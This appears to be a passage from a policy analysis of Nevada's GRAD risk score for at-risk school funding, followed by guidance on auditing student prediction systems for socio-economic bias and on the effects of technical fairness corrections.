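The main argument for the score is that the lunch count included too many pupils. In 2023–24, 82% of pupils were eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, partly because many schools give free meals to everyone. Megan Peterson, a deputy superintendent in the state education department, told Lieberman that under the lunch count the extra money came to less than $200 to $300 per pupil, too little to pay for any service.

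The narrower count explains only part of the rise to more than $3,000 per pupil. At $300 each, 288,000 pupils would have cost about $86 million, but the state spent $198.7 million on at-risk pupils in 2023–24. That sum would have given every pupil in the old count about $690. The table shows what different counts would mean at 2025 funding levels. Both direct certification estimates exclude English learners and special education pupils.

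| Who counts as at risk | Pupils | Cost at $3,294 each | Amount per pupil if the total stays at $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by GRAD score | 60,793 | $200 million | $3,294 |
| Directly certified (advocates' estimate) | about 95,000 | $313 million | $2,100 |
| Directly certified (Tanner and colleagues) | 143,433 | $472 million | $1,400 |
| Old lunch count | 288,000 | $949 million | $700 |

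Peterson's objection is a strong argument against the lunch count but a much weaker one against direct certification, which would still give schools a useful sum for each pupil.

The score does send a larger share of the money to pupils from families with confirmed low incomes. All directly certified pupils qualify for free lunch, so they made up about half of lunch-eligible pupils (42 out of 82), but they make up 74% of flagged pupils. These shares are only a rough guide to where the at-risk money goes, because they include some pupils whom the state funds under other categories.

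Some schools with many poor pupils still lost a lot of money. Mater Academy, a group of three charter schools, had about 1,700 at-risk pupils under the lunch rule and 45 under the score. The 1,700 would have brought in roughly $510,000, at about $300 each, while the 45 brought in about $141,000.

### The effect of the cap and the effect of the model

The fall from 288,000 pupils to 63,000 came mainly from the cap. If the legislature had kept family income as the measure but funded only the poorest fifth, the number would have fallen by a similar amount. The state could also keep the GRAD score and fund the lowest two-fifths.

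Directly certified pupils make up 42% of all pupils, so a 20% cap would leave out at least 52% of them even if every flag went to a directly certified pupil. The actual share left out is 65%. The cap therefore accounts for 52 of the 65 percentage points, and the model accounts for the other 13 by ranking some better-off pupils as higher-risk.

The cap also explains much of the complaint that schools get nothing for pupils with very poor results. About 34% of pupils scored at the lowest level in reading and writing. A cap of 20% of pupils could cover at most about 60% of that group, and the score flagged 39% of it.

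Because the cap is a fixed share, the state flags a fifth of pupils however many are struggling. State officials told Lieberman they were pleased that the share of pupils counted as at-risk was now closer to the share who don't graduate on time. But the legislature chose the 20%, so the similarity isn't evidence that the model finds the right pupils.

Nevada's third decision was to set a flat amount for every pupil below the cutoff. A school received the full sum for a pupil who scored 72 and nothing for one who scored 73. David Knight, a school finance researcher at the University of Washington, would have reduced the money gradually as scores rose. New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (2024) proposes some extra money for every low-income pupil and more for those with greater needs. Either change could remove the sharp cutoff while keeping the predictions.

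### Yearly turnover

The number of funded pupils fell by only 3.6% between 2022–23 and 2023–24, but nearly half of the individual pupils changed. Tanner and colleagues compared this with what would have happened under direct certification.

| | GRAD score | Direct certification (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in the 2022–23 count | 63,047 | 149,340 |
| Still in the count a year later | 33,639 (53%) | 107,167 (72%) |
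| No longer in the count | 29,408 (47%) | 42,174 (28%) |
| New to the count | 27,154 (43%) | 36,271 (24%) |

Of the 29,408 pupils who dropped out of the count, 10,428 had left Nevada's public schools and 1,996 had moved to special education or English learner funding. The other 16,984 no longer had a score in the lowest fifth. Among pupils who were still enrolled and hadn't moved to another kind of funding, about 34% lost their at-risk status because of their score. Under direct certification the figure would have been 14% or 16%. (The report's main table and its appendix swap the numbers for pupils who lost certification and pupils who left.)

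The cap probably causes about half of this difference. If scores follow a bell curve and 34% of pupils in the lowest fifth leave it from one year to the next, the two years' scores correlate at about 0.82. With the same correlation, only about 23% of pupils in the lowest two-fifths, a group about as large as the directly certified one, would leave that group. The rest of the difference would come from the score itself, which changes more easily than a family's benefit status. This estimate is rough, and any retraining of the model between the two counts could also have moved pupils across the cutoff.

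Turnover is a bigger problem for a district if its gains and losses don't cancel out. Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, had 53,670 funded pupils in the first year and only 49 fewer in the second. Washoe County, which includes Reno, lost 1,833 of its 5,057 funded pupils, or 36%. Under direct certification it would have lost 7%. A district representative told legislators that the district's at-risk money had fallen from $15 million to $10 million. In Lincoln County, the count rose from 43 to 70.

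Clark County's stability may not have lasted. *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage*, published in May 2026 by the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now, reports that the district lost $36 million in at-risk funding in the past school year. That is the at-risk funding for roughly 11,000 pupils.

#### Losing money by improving

Educate Nevada Now calls this "punishing success". Suppose a school has 100 funded pupils and spends the $329,400 on tutors. If tutoring lifts 30 pupils above the cutoff, the school loses about $99,000 and may have to dismiss some of the tutors who helped them. Direct certification doesn't create this penalty, because a school's teaching doesn't affect whether a family receives food assistance.

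The group cites the nearly 17,000 pupils who lost their status as evidence that this is already happening, but the new money can't have raised those pupils' scores. Schools had been receiving it for only a few months when the state took the October 2023 count, and that count used records from the previous school year. The incentive could still matter in later years, once schools have had time to spend the money.

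Defenders of the score can reply that the money should move to the pupils now most likely to fail. That is reasonable if pupils keep their gains after the support ends. If they don't, the same pupils could move in and out of the count, with schools hiring and dismissing staff to match.

### Whether poverty is itself a need

The two sides also disagree about what at-risk money is for. New America and Educate Nevada Now argue that poor pupils need more resources whether or not a model predicts that they will graduate. One principal told Educate Nevada Now that a homeless pupil whom staff had worked hard to keep on track didn't qualify under the score. Such a pupil may be doing well only because of support that costs the school money. Paul Johnson, finance chief of the rural White Pine district, asked whether schools should deal only with the risk of not graduating or also with pupils' social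 and emotional development.

Tanner and colleagues argue that a measure tied to graduation will target that outcome better than a broad category such as poverty, because not everyone in the category needs the same support. They are right about predicting failure, but the pupils at highest risk aren't always the ones who benefit most from help.

The evaluation's only evidence on benefit is indirect, because it concerns the extra support Nevada gives to schools with its lowest rating, one star, and not the at-risk money itself. Tanner and colleagues compared schools just below and just above the threshold for that rating. In Clark County, the support raised maths scores by an estimated 0.33 standard deviations for all pupils but 0.20 for flagged pupils, and the second estimate is significant only at the 10% level. In reading and writing, the estimated effect for flagged pupils was 0.08, which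 could easily be due to chance. The pupils at highest risk may gain less than others from help that goes to a whole school.

Direct certification is the better measure if the funding is meant to cover the extra cost of educating poor children, even though it misses some families. If the funding is meant to prevent late graduation and dropout, the risk score is a sensible starting point, but Nevada would still need to show that the money reduces them.

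### A public list with secret weights

Infinite Campus has published the list of factors in the score but not how much each one counts. The company denies being secretive and points out that district officials can see pupils' scores in real time. But a principal who sees a score of 74 can't tell what produced it. The Nevada Independent reports that some principals didn't know what the factors were and so may not have been recording the right information. A school could lose money because of gaps in its records, even if its pupils needed as much help as those elsewhere.

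Secrecy also prevents the public from knowing how much family income still matters. Income could be a leading predictor or add almost nothing once the model has marks and attendance. The strong overlap with direct certification fits either possibility, because poorer pupils tend to have lower marks and more absences.

New America goes too far in arguing that nobody can meaningfully evaluate the score without knowing how the company calculates it. Nevada holds both the scores and the graduation records, so it could check how often predictions came true for poor and better-off pupils without seeing the formula. Secrecy is a more serious problem for schools and families who want to challenge a particular result, and for legislators who have to explain to voters why one school gets money and another doesn't.

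### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

The funding commission, which advises the state on the formula, had already voted in March 2024 to recommend removing the 20% cap and letting the State Board set the number of at-risk pupils every two years. The cap remained in place after the 2025 legislative session. Amanda Morgan, the director of Educate Nevada Now, helped draft that year's education bill. According to the minutes of the Nevada State Board of Education's *"At-Risk" Subcommittee Meeting* (2025), she said the drafters had removed the cap but had to put it back because a separate spending bill had already fixed the amount per pupil. As passed in June, the Nevada Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 460* (2025) instead required the commission to review how at-risk pupils are counted and have a third party verify the method.

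The subcommittee looked for a replacement for the score throughout the summer and autumn of 2025. In August it considered four models that combined direct certification with low test scores. According to the Nevada State Board of Education's minutes, these would have identified only about 10–20% of some 120,000 directly certified pupils, or 12,000–24,000. In October the chair suggested counting directly certified pupils who were below grade level, which would cover far more pupils, since 82.5% of those certified through food assistance weren't proficient in maths.

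According to the Nevada State Board of Education, a deputy attorney general explained at the same October meeting that the law lets the board choose the criteria. The board can therefore drop the GRAD score on its own, but only the legislature can remove the cap. The subcommittee didn't adopt a new definition at that meeting.

When the commission discussed the WestEd evaluation in November 2025, members asked for ways to smooth out yearly swings in funding and for work on a simpler, more transparent index that could match the score's accuracy, according to the Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025). In February 2026 the commission supported letting a pupil receive more than one kind of extra funding, such as at-risk and English learner money, if the state increases total funding. The Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) from April show that its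 at-risk group was waiting for data on the effects of current spending, due in June or July, before recommending changes.

The law allows the commission to request one bill for the next regular session. In May 2026, Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) listed removal of the cap as one of four possible topics and noted that the cap was still law. The commission had a draft of its request before it on 12 June, as the Nevada Department of Education's *June 12, 2026 Commission on School Funding (CSF) Support Materials* (2026) page shows. By November, state and district officials were proposing changes to help districts with falling enrolment, according to Hernandez (2026), in *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?*

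The 2023 rule was still in force in May 2026. Under it, schools receive at-risk money for pupils in the lowest fifth of GRAD scores, except those funded as English learners or through special education. The amount was $3,301 per pupil in fiscal year 2026 (Nevada Department of Education, 2026). The legislature's next regular session begins in February 2027, so the one-fifth cap is likely to remain at least until then.

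## How to audit a school prediction system for socio-economic bias

Nevada could do part of an audit without knowing the company's formula, by comparing its GRAD scores with the graduation records of poorer and better-off pupils. A full audit for socio-economic bias goes beyond an accuracy test, which checks a model's predictions against the outcome label for pupils who weren't in the training data. It covers the whole system, including whether the label is the right one, how good the SES records are, which pupils the errors affect and what staff do with the flags.

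A model can predict accurately and still be impossible to audit for socio-economic bias. McConvey and colleagues built a version of an Ontario college's early warning model. Their version had an AUC of 0.86, which is good for predictions made before students have any college grades, but the college's records were too incomplete to compare the model's errors by family background.

### The steps of an audit

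| Step | Data needed | Finding that should stop or change the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision the score feeds | Who sees the score, what they do with it and how many pupils they can help | Nobody can name an action, or staff also use the score to exclude pupils |
| 2. Examine the outcome label | The reason for each bad outcome and who decided it | Many recorded failures aren't what the help is meant to prevent, or biased staff decisions produced them |
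| 3. Check the SES records | The source and date of each record, and the results of pupils without one | So many records are missing that the comparison could come out either way |
| 4. Compare errors between groups | Scores as staff received them, later results, SES, race, sex and disability | Pupils at equal risk get different scores, or the system misses many more poor pupils |
| 5. Compare with simpler alternatives | Flags for the same pupils from a checklist and from a model without SES | An alternative finds nearly as many pupils who go on to have the bad outcome |
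| 6. Check what staff did | A log of contacts and help for every pupil, flagged or not | Staff ignore the flags, or flagged poor pupils get less help than other flagged pupils |
| 7. Check whether pupils gained | Results of similar pupils with and without a flag | A large enough study finds no gain, or finds that some pupils lose |

The order matters. If the label is wrong, for example, equal error rates mean little, because they compare the predictions with the wrong result.

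A district should also decide in advance what would make it stop using the system. The Markup reports that Wisconsin had known since 2021 that its dropout predictions weren't fair, but the state kept the system running until October 2023. If officials had set a limit beforehand, they would have had to act on the finding or explain why not.

### The decision, the label and the missing records

The first step is to identify each decision a score is used for, since there may be several. In Racine, for example, middle schools used Wisconsin's labels to choose pupils for a separate programme, although the state meant the labels for directing help. False alarms matter much more when the labels are used to place pupils, so an audit has to judge each use separately.

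The Ontario college labels students as successful if they complete their programme in the allowed time and as unsuccessful otherwise. McConvey and colleagues point out that the unsuccessful group combines students who failed, ran out of money, chose the wrong programme or transferred to another institution. A student who left for lack of money may need a grant, and tutoring wouldn't help. An auditor could take 100 students labelled unsuccessful and sort them by reason. If 40 had transferred or left for financial reasons, the college would be using the wrong label to decide who gets tutoring.

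Missing SES records can hide a gap between groups. Suppose 260 pupils in a district fail to graduate on time. The system missed 30 of the 100 known to be poor and 30 of the 100 known to be better off, so it looks even-handed. But it also missed 36 of the 60 with no SES record. If all 60 are poor, the miss rate is 41% for poor pupils (66 of 160) and 30% for the others. If all 60 are better off, the rates are reversed. To tell which group the system serves worse, the district would have to find out more about these 60 pupils' families, perhaps from benefit records or by contacting a random sample.

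### Comparing small groups

A system can fail pupils who are both poor and disabled even if separate comparisons by SES and by disability look acceptable. An auditor therefore needs to check combinations of SES with race, sex and disability, but these groups are often very small.

Suppose a district has 40 poor pupils with disabilities and flags 12 of them, or 30%. If *p* is this rate and *n* the number of pupils, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

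p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives a range of 16% to 44%. The miss rate is even less certain, because it depends only on the pupils who fail to graduate on time. If 8 of the 40 fail to graduate on time and the system missed 4 of them, the miss rate is 50%. The formula above is unreliable for so few pupils, but Wilson's method, a standard alternative, gives an interval of about 22% to 78%. If the miss rate for all poor pupils is 30%, the district can't tell whether the rate for those with disabilities is higher or lower.

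To estimate a miss rate of 30% to within 5 percentage points for poor pupils with disabilities, an auditor needs about 320 such pupils who failed to graduate on time. If 20% of the group fail to graduate on time, that means a sample of about 1,600. A district can get closer to this number by combining several years of data, but if the developer retrains the model every year, the result is an average over different models. Combining data from districts that use the same model avoids this problem.

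An audit can detect a large difference in error rates even when a group is small. McConvey and colleagues tested their model on 42,138 students, of whom only 42 had no recorded gender or a gender other than male or female. The model wrongly predicted failure for a third of the students in this group who went on to succeed. The confidence interval runs from 12% to 57%, but even its lower end is above the rates for women (3%) and men (7%). This is good evidence that there is a gap, but not of how large it is. The reason for the gap is less clear, because the group combines non-binary students with students who declined to answer and students whose data were missing.

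An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level will find about one difference by chance alone. The auditor should therefore list the most important comparisons before seeing the results and check any surprising finding in the next year group.

### Simpler alternatives and the effects on pupils

To compare the model fairly with a checklist, the auditor should have both flag the same number of pupils. Suppose each flags 150, and the model finds 60 of the 100 pupils who won't graduate on time, while a checklist of absences and failed courses finds 57. The district may prefer the checklist, because staff can see why it flagged a pupil and can correct a wrong entry. The auditor should also check which pupils each method finds, since two methods with similar totals can find different numbers of poor pupils.

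Only the developer can remove SES from a commercial model and retrain it. A college can train its own copy. McConvey and colleagues did this, but couldn't verify that the copy's predictions matched the real system's. A test on a copy can therefore give evidence that SES adds little, but can't prove it for the model in use.

Checking what staff did with the predictions requires records that schools often don't keep. Staff in Cudahy, Wisconsin, told The Markup that they hadn't known about the state's dropout predictions and didn't use them. An audit of the scores alone would miss that, in a district like this, the scores neither help nor harm pupils, however accurate or fair they are.

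The last step requires comparing similar pupils, such as those just above and below a threshold, or allocating limited places at random. A simulation is easier to run but provides weaker evidence. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) describes a tool that estimates whether a rule for offering support would widen or narrow gaps in dropout rates between groups. It calculates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random samples drawn from the same students. The tool compares students by gender and disability, and a college could add SES. Because it assumes how well the support works, a college can use it to identify a badly chosen rule but not to show that students benefited.

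### A worked example from the Canary Islands

AEQUITAS, a European project on fairness in AI, examined a planned system to predict primary pupils' later results. Schools in the Canary Islands would use the predictions to offer remedial teaching to some pupils and enrichment to high achievers.

The data came from the islands' education evaluation agency and covered four school years, from 2015–16 to 2018–19. They included test scores in maths, Spanish and English, and questionnaires for pupils, families, teachers and principals. The table had 83,857 rows and 554 columns, but many pupils appeared twice. The model was meant to predict later performance from third-grade records. The agency tested all third and sixth graders in 2015–16 and all sixth graders in 2018–19, but the rest of the data came from samples of just over 3,000 pupils per grade and year. Essentially only one year group could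 therefore be followed from third to sixth grade, which is too few to show whether the predictions would hold for later pupils.

#### Problems in the data

In each year group, family background data was missing for about 20–40% of pupils because their families hadn't returned the questionnaire. AEQUITAS warns that these families may differ from the rest, for instance by having children with lower marks or an immigrant background. Some pupils also missed the tests, usually those from disadvantaged homes. The project also lists bias from motivated parents and teachers choosing better schools.

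Its most useful finding came from mapping how information reaches the people who decide which pupils get help. Schools were already giving some pupils extra support, but the data didn't show which ones. If tutoring had helped many pupils with weak third-grade scores catch up, the model would rate later pupils with similar scores as low-risk, and a school might withdraw the tutoring that had helped. The missing records also prevented anyone from checking whether the support worked.

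AEQUITAS also held two workshops. Participants in the first considered whether schools should use AI for this purpose at all. They found it acceptable if the system was transparent and free of bias and gave parents and pupils a way to challenge it. But they assessed only this system, without comparing it with a non-AI alternative. The second workshop covered risks to fundamental rights, such as education and non-discrimination. Much of that discussion was speculative because participants knew too little about how the system worked.

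#### Results of the fairness tests

The project compared groups using standard fairness measures and also conditional demographic disparity, which compares predictions for different groups among pupils who share some circumstance, such as study time. The gaps were much smaller with this measure, and many more versions of the model counted as fair, even though the models hadn't changed. If poorer pupils study less because they have no quiet room or must look after siblings, comparing only pupils with equal study time hides part of their disadvantage. The measure is useful for finding where a gap comes from, but a smaller figure doesn't show that the predictions are fair.

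AEQUITAS then tried three corrections. The best, by its account, estimates how much of each pupil's result comes from circumstances such as SES and parental education, and trains the model on the remainder. The project attributes the remainder to individual effort, although it also includes illness, luck and the quality of teaching. AEQUITAS reports that this method reduced gaps between groups without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. But it describes the improvement only in words, without error rates for poor and better-off pupils, so readers can't judge how large it was.

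Whether a model should correct for family background by comparing pupils with the average for similar families depends on the decision. Suppose pupils from poor families score 450 on average and those from rich families 560. A poor pupil with 430 is 20 points below the average for similar families, while a rich pupil with 500 is 60 points below. The corrected model would rank the rich pupil as further behind, although the poor pupil's score is 70 points lower, so it is a bad way to choose pupils for remedial teaching. It suits enrichment better, because a poor pupil with 540 would rank above a rich pupil with 600.

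In tests with artificially unbalanced data, the correction became less effective once a group made up less than about 5% of pupils. AEQUITAS concludes that schools need better data on such groups and can't rely on an algorithm to correct the problem. It also recommends recording what support each pupil receives. The last two steps of an audit require these records.

### How many states have checked

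Few American states seem to have compared their systems' results between groups. In The Markup's 2023 survey of states, only Wisconsin and Montana said they had examined results by race. The survey concerned race, so it doesn't show how many states had checked by family income. Some states may have checked since, and districts or software companies may have done checks that state officials didn't know about.

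### European law

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of "high-risk" systems to examine their data for possible bias, and public bodies that use such systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in education, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

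Systems on the market before December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Orrick gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A state school could therefore use an existing system for more than three years before these duties apply.

Many early warning systems may not count as high-risk at all. The amended text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* lists four uses in education:

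- deciding admission or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can access
- detecting cheating in tests

Predicting dropout isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, don't include it among their education examples either. They class a tool that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced course as high-risk, even if teachers can overrule it. They exclude platforms that track students' engagement and progress only to inform teachers. On this reading, the rules probably wouldn't cover a list of pupils for a counsellor to contact, but they would apply if a school used the same scores to assign pupils to classes.

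The act exempts some systems that perform only minor or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics. Giving a pupil a risk score is profiling, so a system that does this for one of the listed uses couldn't claim the exemption. The act bans only certain kinds of profiling and otherwise treats it as a reason for stricter rules, so AEQUITAS overgeneralises when it calls profiling a prohibited practice.

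Even for high-risk systems, the law doesn't clearly require a comparison by SES. When the European Commission warns about repeating past discrimination in education, it names women, certain age groups, people with disabilities, and people of certain ethnic origins or sexual orientations, but not poor people. These groups are only examples, but a developer who checked only them could easily believe it had done enough.

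The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart require an organisation to assess the risks before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to endanger people's rights. This explicitly includes systematic scoring that leads to significant decisions about people. A school that uses risk scores to sort pupils would therefore normally need an assessment, but it could complete one without comparing error rates between rich and poor pupils.

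The 2026 amendment also makes it easier to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect bias. Organisations must show that using the data is strictly necessary and follow safeguards such as restricting access and deleting the data promptly. Family income isn't in this protected category, so the change mainly helps with checks that combine SES with ethnicity or disability. Orrick notes that the amendment doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

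### American federal and state rules

The US government has removed one reason for schools to check their systems. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Federal rules had also covered neutral policies with unequal effects, known as disparate impact. The U.S. Department of Education (2026) abolished this part of its rules, effective 24 July. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that the department did not seek public comment beforehand and 60 civil rights groups objected.

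The U.S. Department of Education argues that the old rules pushed schools to consider race in their decisions by letting demographic data alone prove a violation. But demographic data are often the only way to notice bias in a prediction system, because a model can learn a bias that nobody intended. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private parties can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so enforcement had depended largely on the department (Education Week, 2026).

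The old rules covered poverty only indirectly, where a model's use of lunch status disadvantaged one racial group. Intentional discrimination by race remains illegal.

Colorado has also retreated from compulsory assessments. Its 2024 AI law would have required annual impact assessments for high-risk systems, but the state replaced the law before it took effect, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

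The new law covers decisions about educational enrolment and opportunities. Organisations must tell people when an automated system materially influences such a decision. Someone who loses an opportunity can ask for an explanation, correction of wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, a review by a person with the authority to change the result. Schools can adapt the notices they already send under the federal student-privacy law.

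These rights could help a pupil kept out of an advanced course because the school's records wrongly showed 30 absences. They are much less useful for finding bias against a group. A family can challenge its own child's result but can't see whether the system makes the same mistake more often with poor children. Pupils whom an early warning system overlooks may never know they missed anything. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

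### Procurement, cost and secrecy

Where no law requires an audit, a state or district can still make one a condition of buying the software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), a policy memo by J.B. Branch published in June, recommends six measures that states and the federal education department could take under their existing powers:

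1. statewide rules for buying AI
2. impact assessments for high-risk systems
3. a ban or strict limits on predictive policing and police-derived data analysis in schools
4. continued monitoring after purchase, with a procedure for incidents
5. state programmes that give districts technical help and hold vendors to account
6. training for superintendents and other senior staff

The third measure would apply to arrangements like the Pasco County sheriff's list of possible future criminals. The impact assessments and monitoring come closest to an audit. The memo warned districts that unequal effects could raise problems under civil rights laws, including Title VI. That part of its legal case has weakened since June, because the department abolished its disparate-impact rules six weeks later.

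Cost is a serious objection. According to the memo, many districts lack the capacity to evaluate vendors' claims or negotiate protective contracts. A small district that paid for its own audit would also learn little about small groups. The state programmes in the memo could address both problems. Forty districts with eight poor, disabled non-graduates each would together have the 320 pupils needed to estimate the miss rate reasonably precisely, and one team of analysts could do the work for all of them.

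Vendors may also refuse to reveal how their models work. Colorado's new law doesn't require them to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. But, as in Nevada, a district can do most of an audit with only saved scores and its own records. It needs the vendor mainly to test how the model would perform without SES, and the vendor could run that test and hand over the scores without revealing the formula.

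McConvey and colleagues want contracts to require regular audits and to give colleges a remedy when gaps between groups exceed an agreed limit. They warn that a right to audit often achieves little, because the systems are complex and vendors cooperate only reluctantly. They also warn that a single college has little bargaining power in a market with few large suppliers. A state buying for all its districts would have more bargaining power. It could also ask for something more specific than a right to audit, such as a file of every score with its date and the version of the model that produced it.

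## What technical corrections achieve

When an audit finds that a model treats poorer and better-off pupils differently, the developer can correct the training data, the training process, or the model's scores and thresholds. Many of these methods suit lending or hiring, where everybody wants the favourable prediction. In an early warning system, pupils get help when the prediction is unfavourable, so a correction meant to favour a group can take support away from it.

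### Before and during training

Reweighting is a standard correction to training data. It counts some past pupils more than others, until group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. Each pupil's weight is

weight = (share of all pupils in the group × share of all pupils with the outcome) / share of all pupils with both

In the earlier cohort of 1,000 pupils, 80 of the 400 low-income pupils and 30 of the 600 others did not graduate on time, which is 11% of the cohort. If both groups had this rate, the numbers would be 44 and 66. Each of the 80 therefore gets a weight of 44/80, or 0.55, and each of the 30 gets 66/30, or 2.2. Low-income on-time graduates get a weight of 1.11, and other on-time graduates get 0.94.

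A model trained on the weighted data tends to underestimate the risk for low-income pupils. If income were its only predictor, it would give every pupil a risk of 11%, although the true risks are 20% for low-income pupils and 5% for the others. A college that wants to admit more poor applicants might accept that, but a school looking for pupils to help would overlook many who need it. Reweighting is easier to defend when the label is biased, for example because teachers marked poorer pupils unfairly.

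A fairness penalty leaves the data alone and changes the aim of the training. Instead of looking for the model with the smallest average error, the software minimises

average error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much the gap counts. The error could be the squared difference between a pupil's score and the result, which is 1 if the pupil doesn't graduate on time and 0 if they do. The gap could be the difference in average score between low-income and other pupils who graduate on time. The table uses these definitions to compare three possible models for the same cohort. The first two models give 260 pupils a score of 30%. The first gives the remaining pupils 10% or 2%, depending on income, and the second gives them all 4%.

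| Model | Average error | Gap | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses income | 0.084 | 0.145 | 0.099 | 0.113 |
| Ignores income | 0.085 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.104 |
| Gives everyone 11% | 0.098 | 0 | 0.098 | 0.098 |

With no penalty on the gap (λ = 0), the best of the three models is the one that uses income. At λ = 0.1, the best is the one that ignores income, which is only slightly less accurate. At λ = 0.2, the best is the one that gives every pupil the same score. This closes the gap, but the model is useless. The right λ depends on how much accuracy a district would give up for a smaller gap, so no statistical rule can determine it.

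### Separate thresholds

The simplest correction after training is a different threshold for each group. Suppose a calibrated model scores a new cohort with the same base rates:

| Risk score | Low-income pupils (not graduating) | Other pupils (not graduating) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 150 (60) | 25 (10) |
| 20% | 75 (15) | 75 (15) |
| 1–3% | 175 (5) | 500 (5) |

The district flags every pupil whose predicted risk of not graduating is above 30%, then finds the money to support 75 more pupils. It can lower the threshold to 15% either for low-income pupils only or for all other pupils only. Misses (non-graduates who were not flagged) are shown as a share of all non-graduates, and false alarms (graduates who were flagged) as a share of all graduates.

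| | 30% for everyone | 15% for low-income pupils | 15% for other pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils flagged | 175 | 250 | 250 |
| Non-graduates flagged | 70 | 85 | 85 |
| Misses, low-income | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Misses, others | 67% | 67% | 17% |
| False alarms, low-income | 28% | 47% | 28% |
| False alarms, others | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Both changes find 15 more non-graduates and add 60 false alarms. They differ only in which pupils are flagged. *Balancing Act* (Cheng, Pei and Liu, 2025) averages the gap in misses and the gap in false alarms, and treats anything below 20 points as acceptable. By that measure, the single threshold scores 34 points, the lower threshold for low-income pupils 52, and the lower threshold for the others 12, so only the last is acceptable. Yet it gives all 75 new places to better-off pupils and none to the 75 low-income pupils with the same risk.

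The total number of errors stays the same here because the pupils near the two thresholds are equally at risk. When their risks differ, as they usually do, the district finds fewer non-graduates for the same number of places. Narrowing one gap can also widen another. In tests on data with known biases, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that equalising the share of positive cases each group's model caught made the reliability of predictions differ more between groups.

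### Tests on students' records

Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023), in *Inside the Black Box*, tested four corrections on the American survey described earlier, with 15,244 students and 27 predictors. The predictors included socio-economic ones, but the corrections were by race. The main results leave out students with missing data. Before any correction, the models were right about 77% of students, and the random forest made these errors:

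| | Earned a degree | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% |
| Asian | 73% | 6% | 73% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% |

The higher false alarm rates would hurt Black and Hispanic students in admissions. If a college used the same predictions to offer support, it would overlook about two-thirds of the White students who needed it and one-third of the Black students who did.

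Reweighting hardly narrowed the gaps. A second correction to the data, the disparate impact remover, alters the other predictors so that they can't be used to infer a student's race. It helped more, especially for Black students, but didn't equalise predictions for every group.

The two corrections applied during training did better. Exponentiated gradient reduction, which trains the model repeatedly under a fairness limit, narrowed the gaps on all four of the study's measures. The other, a meta fair classifier, narrowed the gaps in error rates but not the gap in how often the model predicted success. Neither removed the gaps completely. Most of the corrections lowered accuracy by one or two points, but the meta fair classifier raised it by 10 to 17 points. A fairness limit normally reduces accuracy, so a gain that large is more likely to come from a difference in the underlying model, or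 a leak of outcome data, than from the limit itself.

In their later summary, Gándara and Anahideh report that corrections during training cut false alarms among Hispanic students from 21% to about 2%. They don't give the corresponding miss rate. A model can reach 2% by hardly ever predicting failure, so the figure doesn't show that the predictions got better.

Smaller tests give mixed results too. In *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation*, Lin and Stinar tested four data corrections for gender bias on four datasets of 145 to 714 students. In one maths course, men's pass rate was 7 percentage points higher than women's, but the model's predicted pass rates differed by 27 points. Reweighting cut the predicted gap to 4 points and raised the AUC from 0.58 to 0.61. Much of the original predicted gap was therefore model error, which reweighting corrected. In the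 smallest dataset, however, reweighting lowered the AUC from 0.77 to 0.60. The disparate impact remover lowered the maths model's AUC to 0.44, worse than guessing.

Outside education, *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) tested reweighting, a constraint during training and separate thresholds in models that predict who will leave opioid addiction treatment. All three narrowed the gaps in false positives between ethnic groups.

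### Corrections by socio-economic status

Few studies test corrections by SES, even when their data would allow it. *FairReweighing* (2025) used records of 22,407 law students that included family income, but treated income as an ordinary input and corrected by race.

Cheng and colleagues applied corrections for bias by lunch status, among other attributes. They predicted which of 215 pupils at seven Indiana high schools would score below 3 out of 5, the usual minimum for college credit, in Advanced Placement statistics. Only 33 of the pupils were eligible for free or reduced-price lunch. Copying the records of underrepresented pupils to balance the data made the models more accurate but widened the gap between groups in the share of pupils predicted to score below 3. Removing lunch status from the balanced data made the predictions less fair.

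These results are weak evidence. The test set held a quarter of the pupils, so only about eight were eligible for subsidised lunch. Even if half of those eight were at risk, a single pupil would change the group's miss rate by 25 points, more than the 20-point limit the study uses. The gain in accuracy is also doubtful. The team seems to have copied records before dividing the pupils into training and test sets, in which case the training data may have included copies of some test pupils' records.

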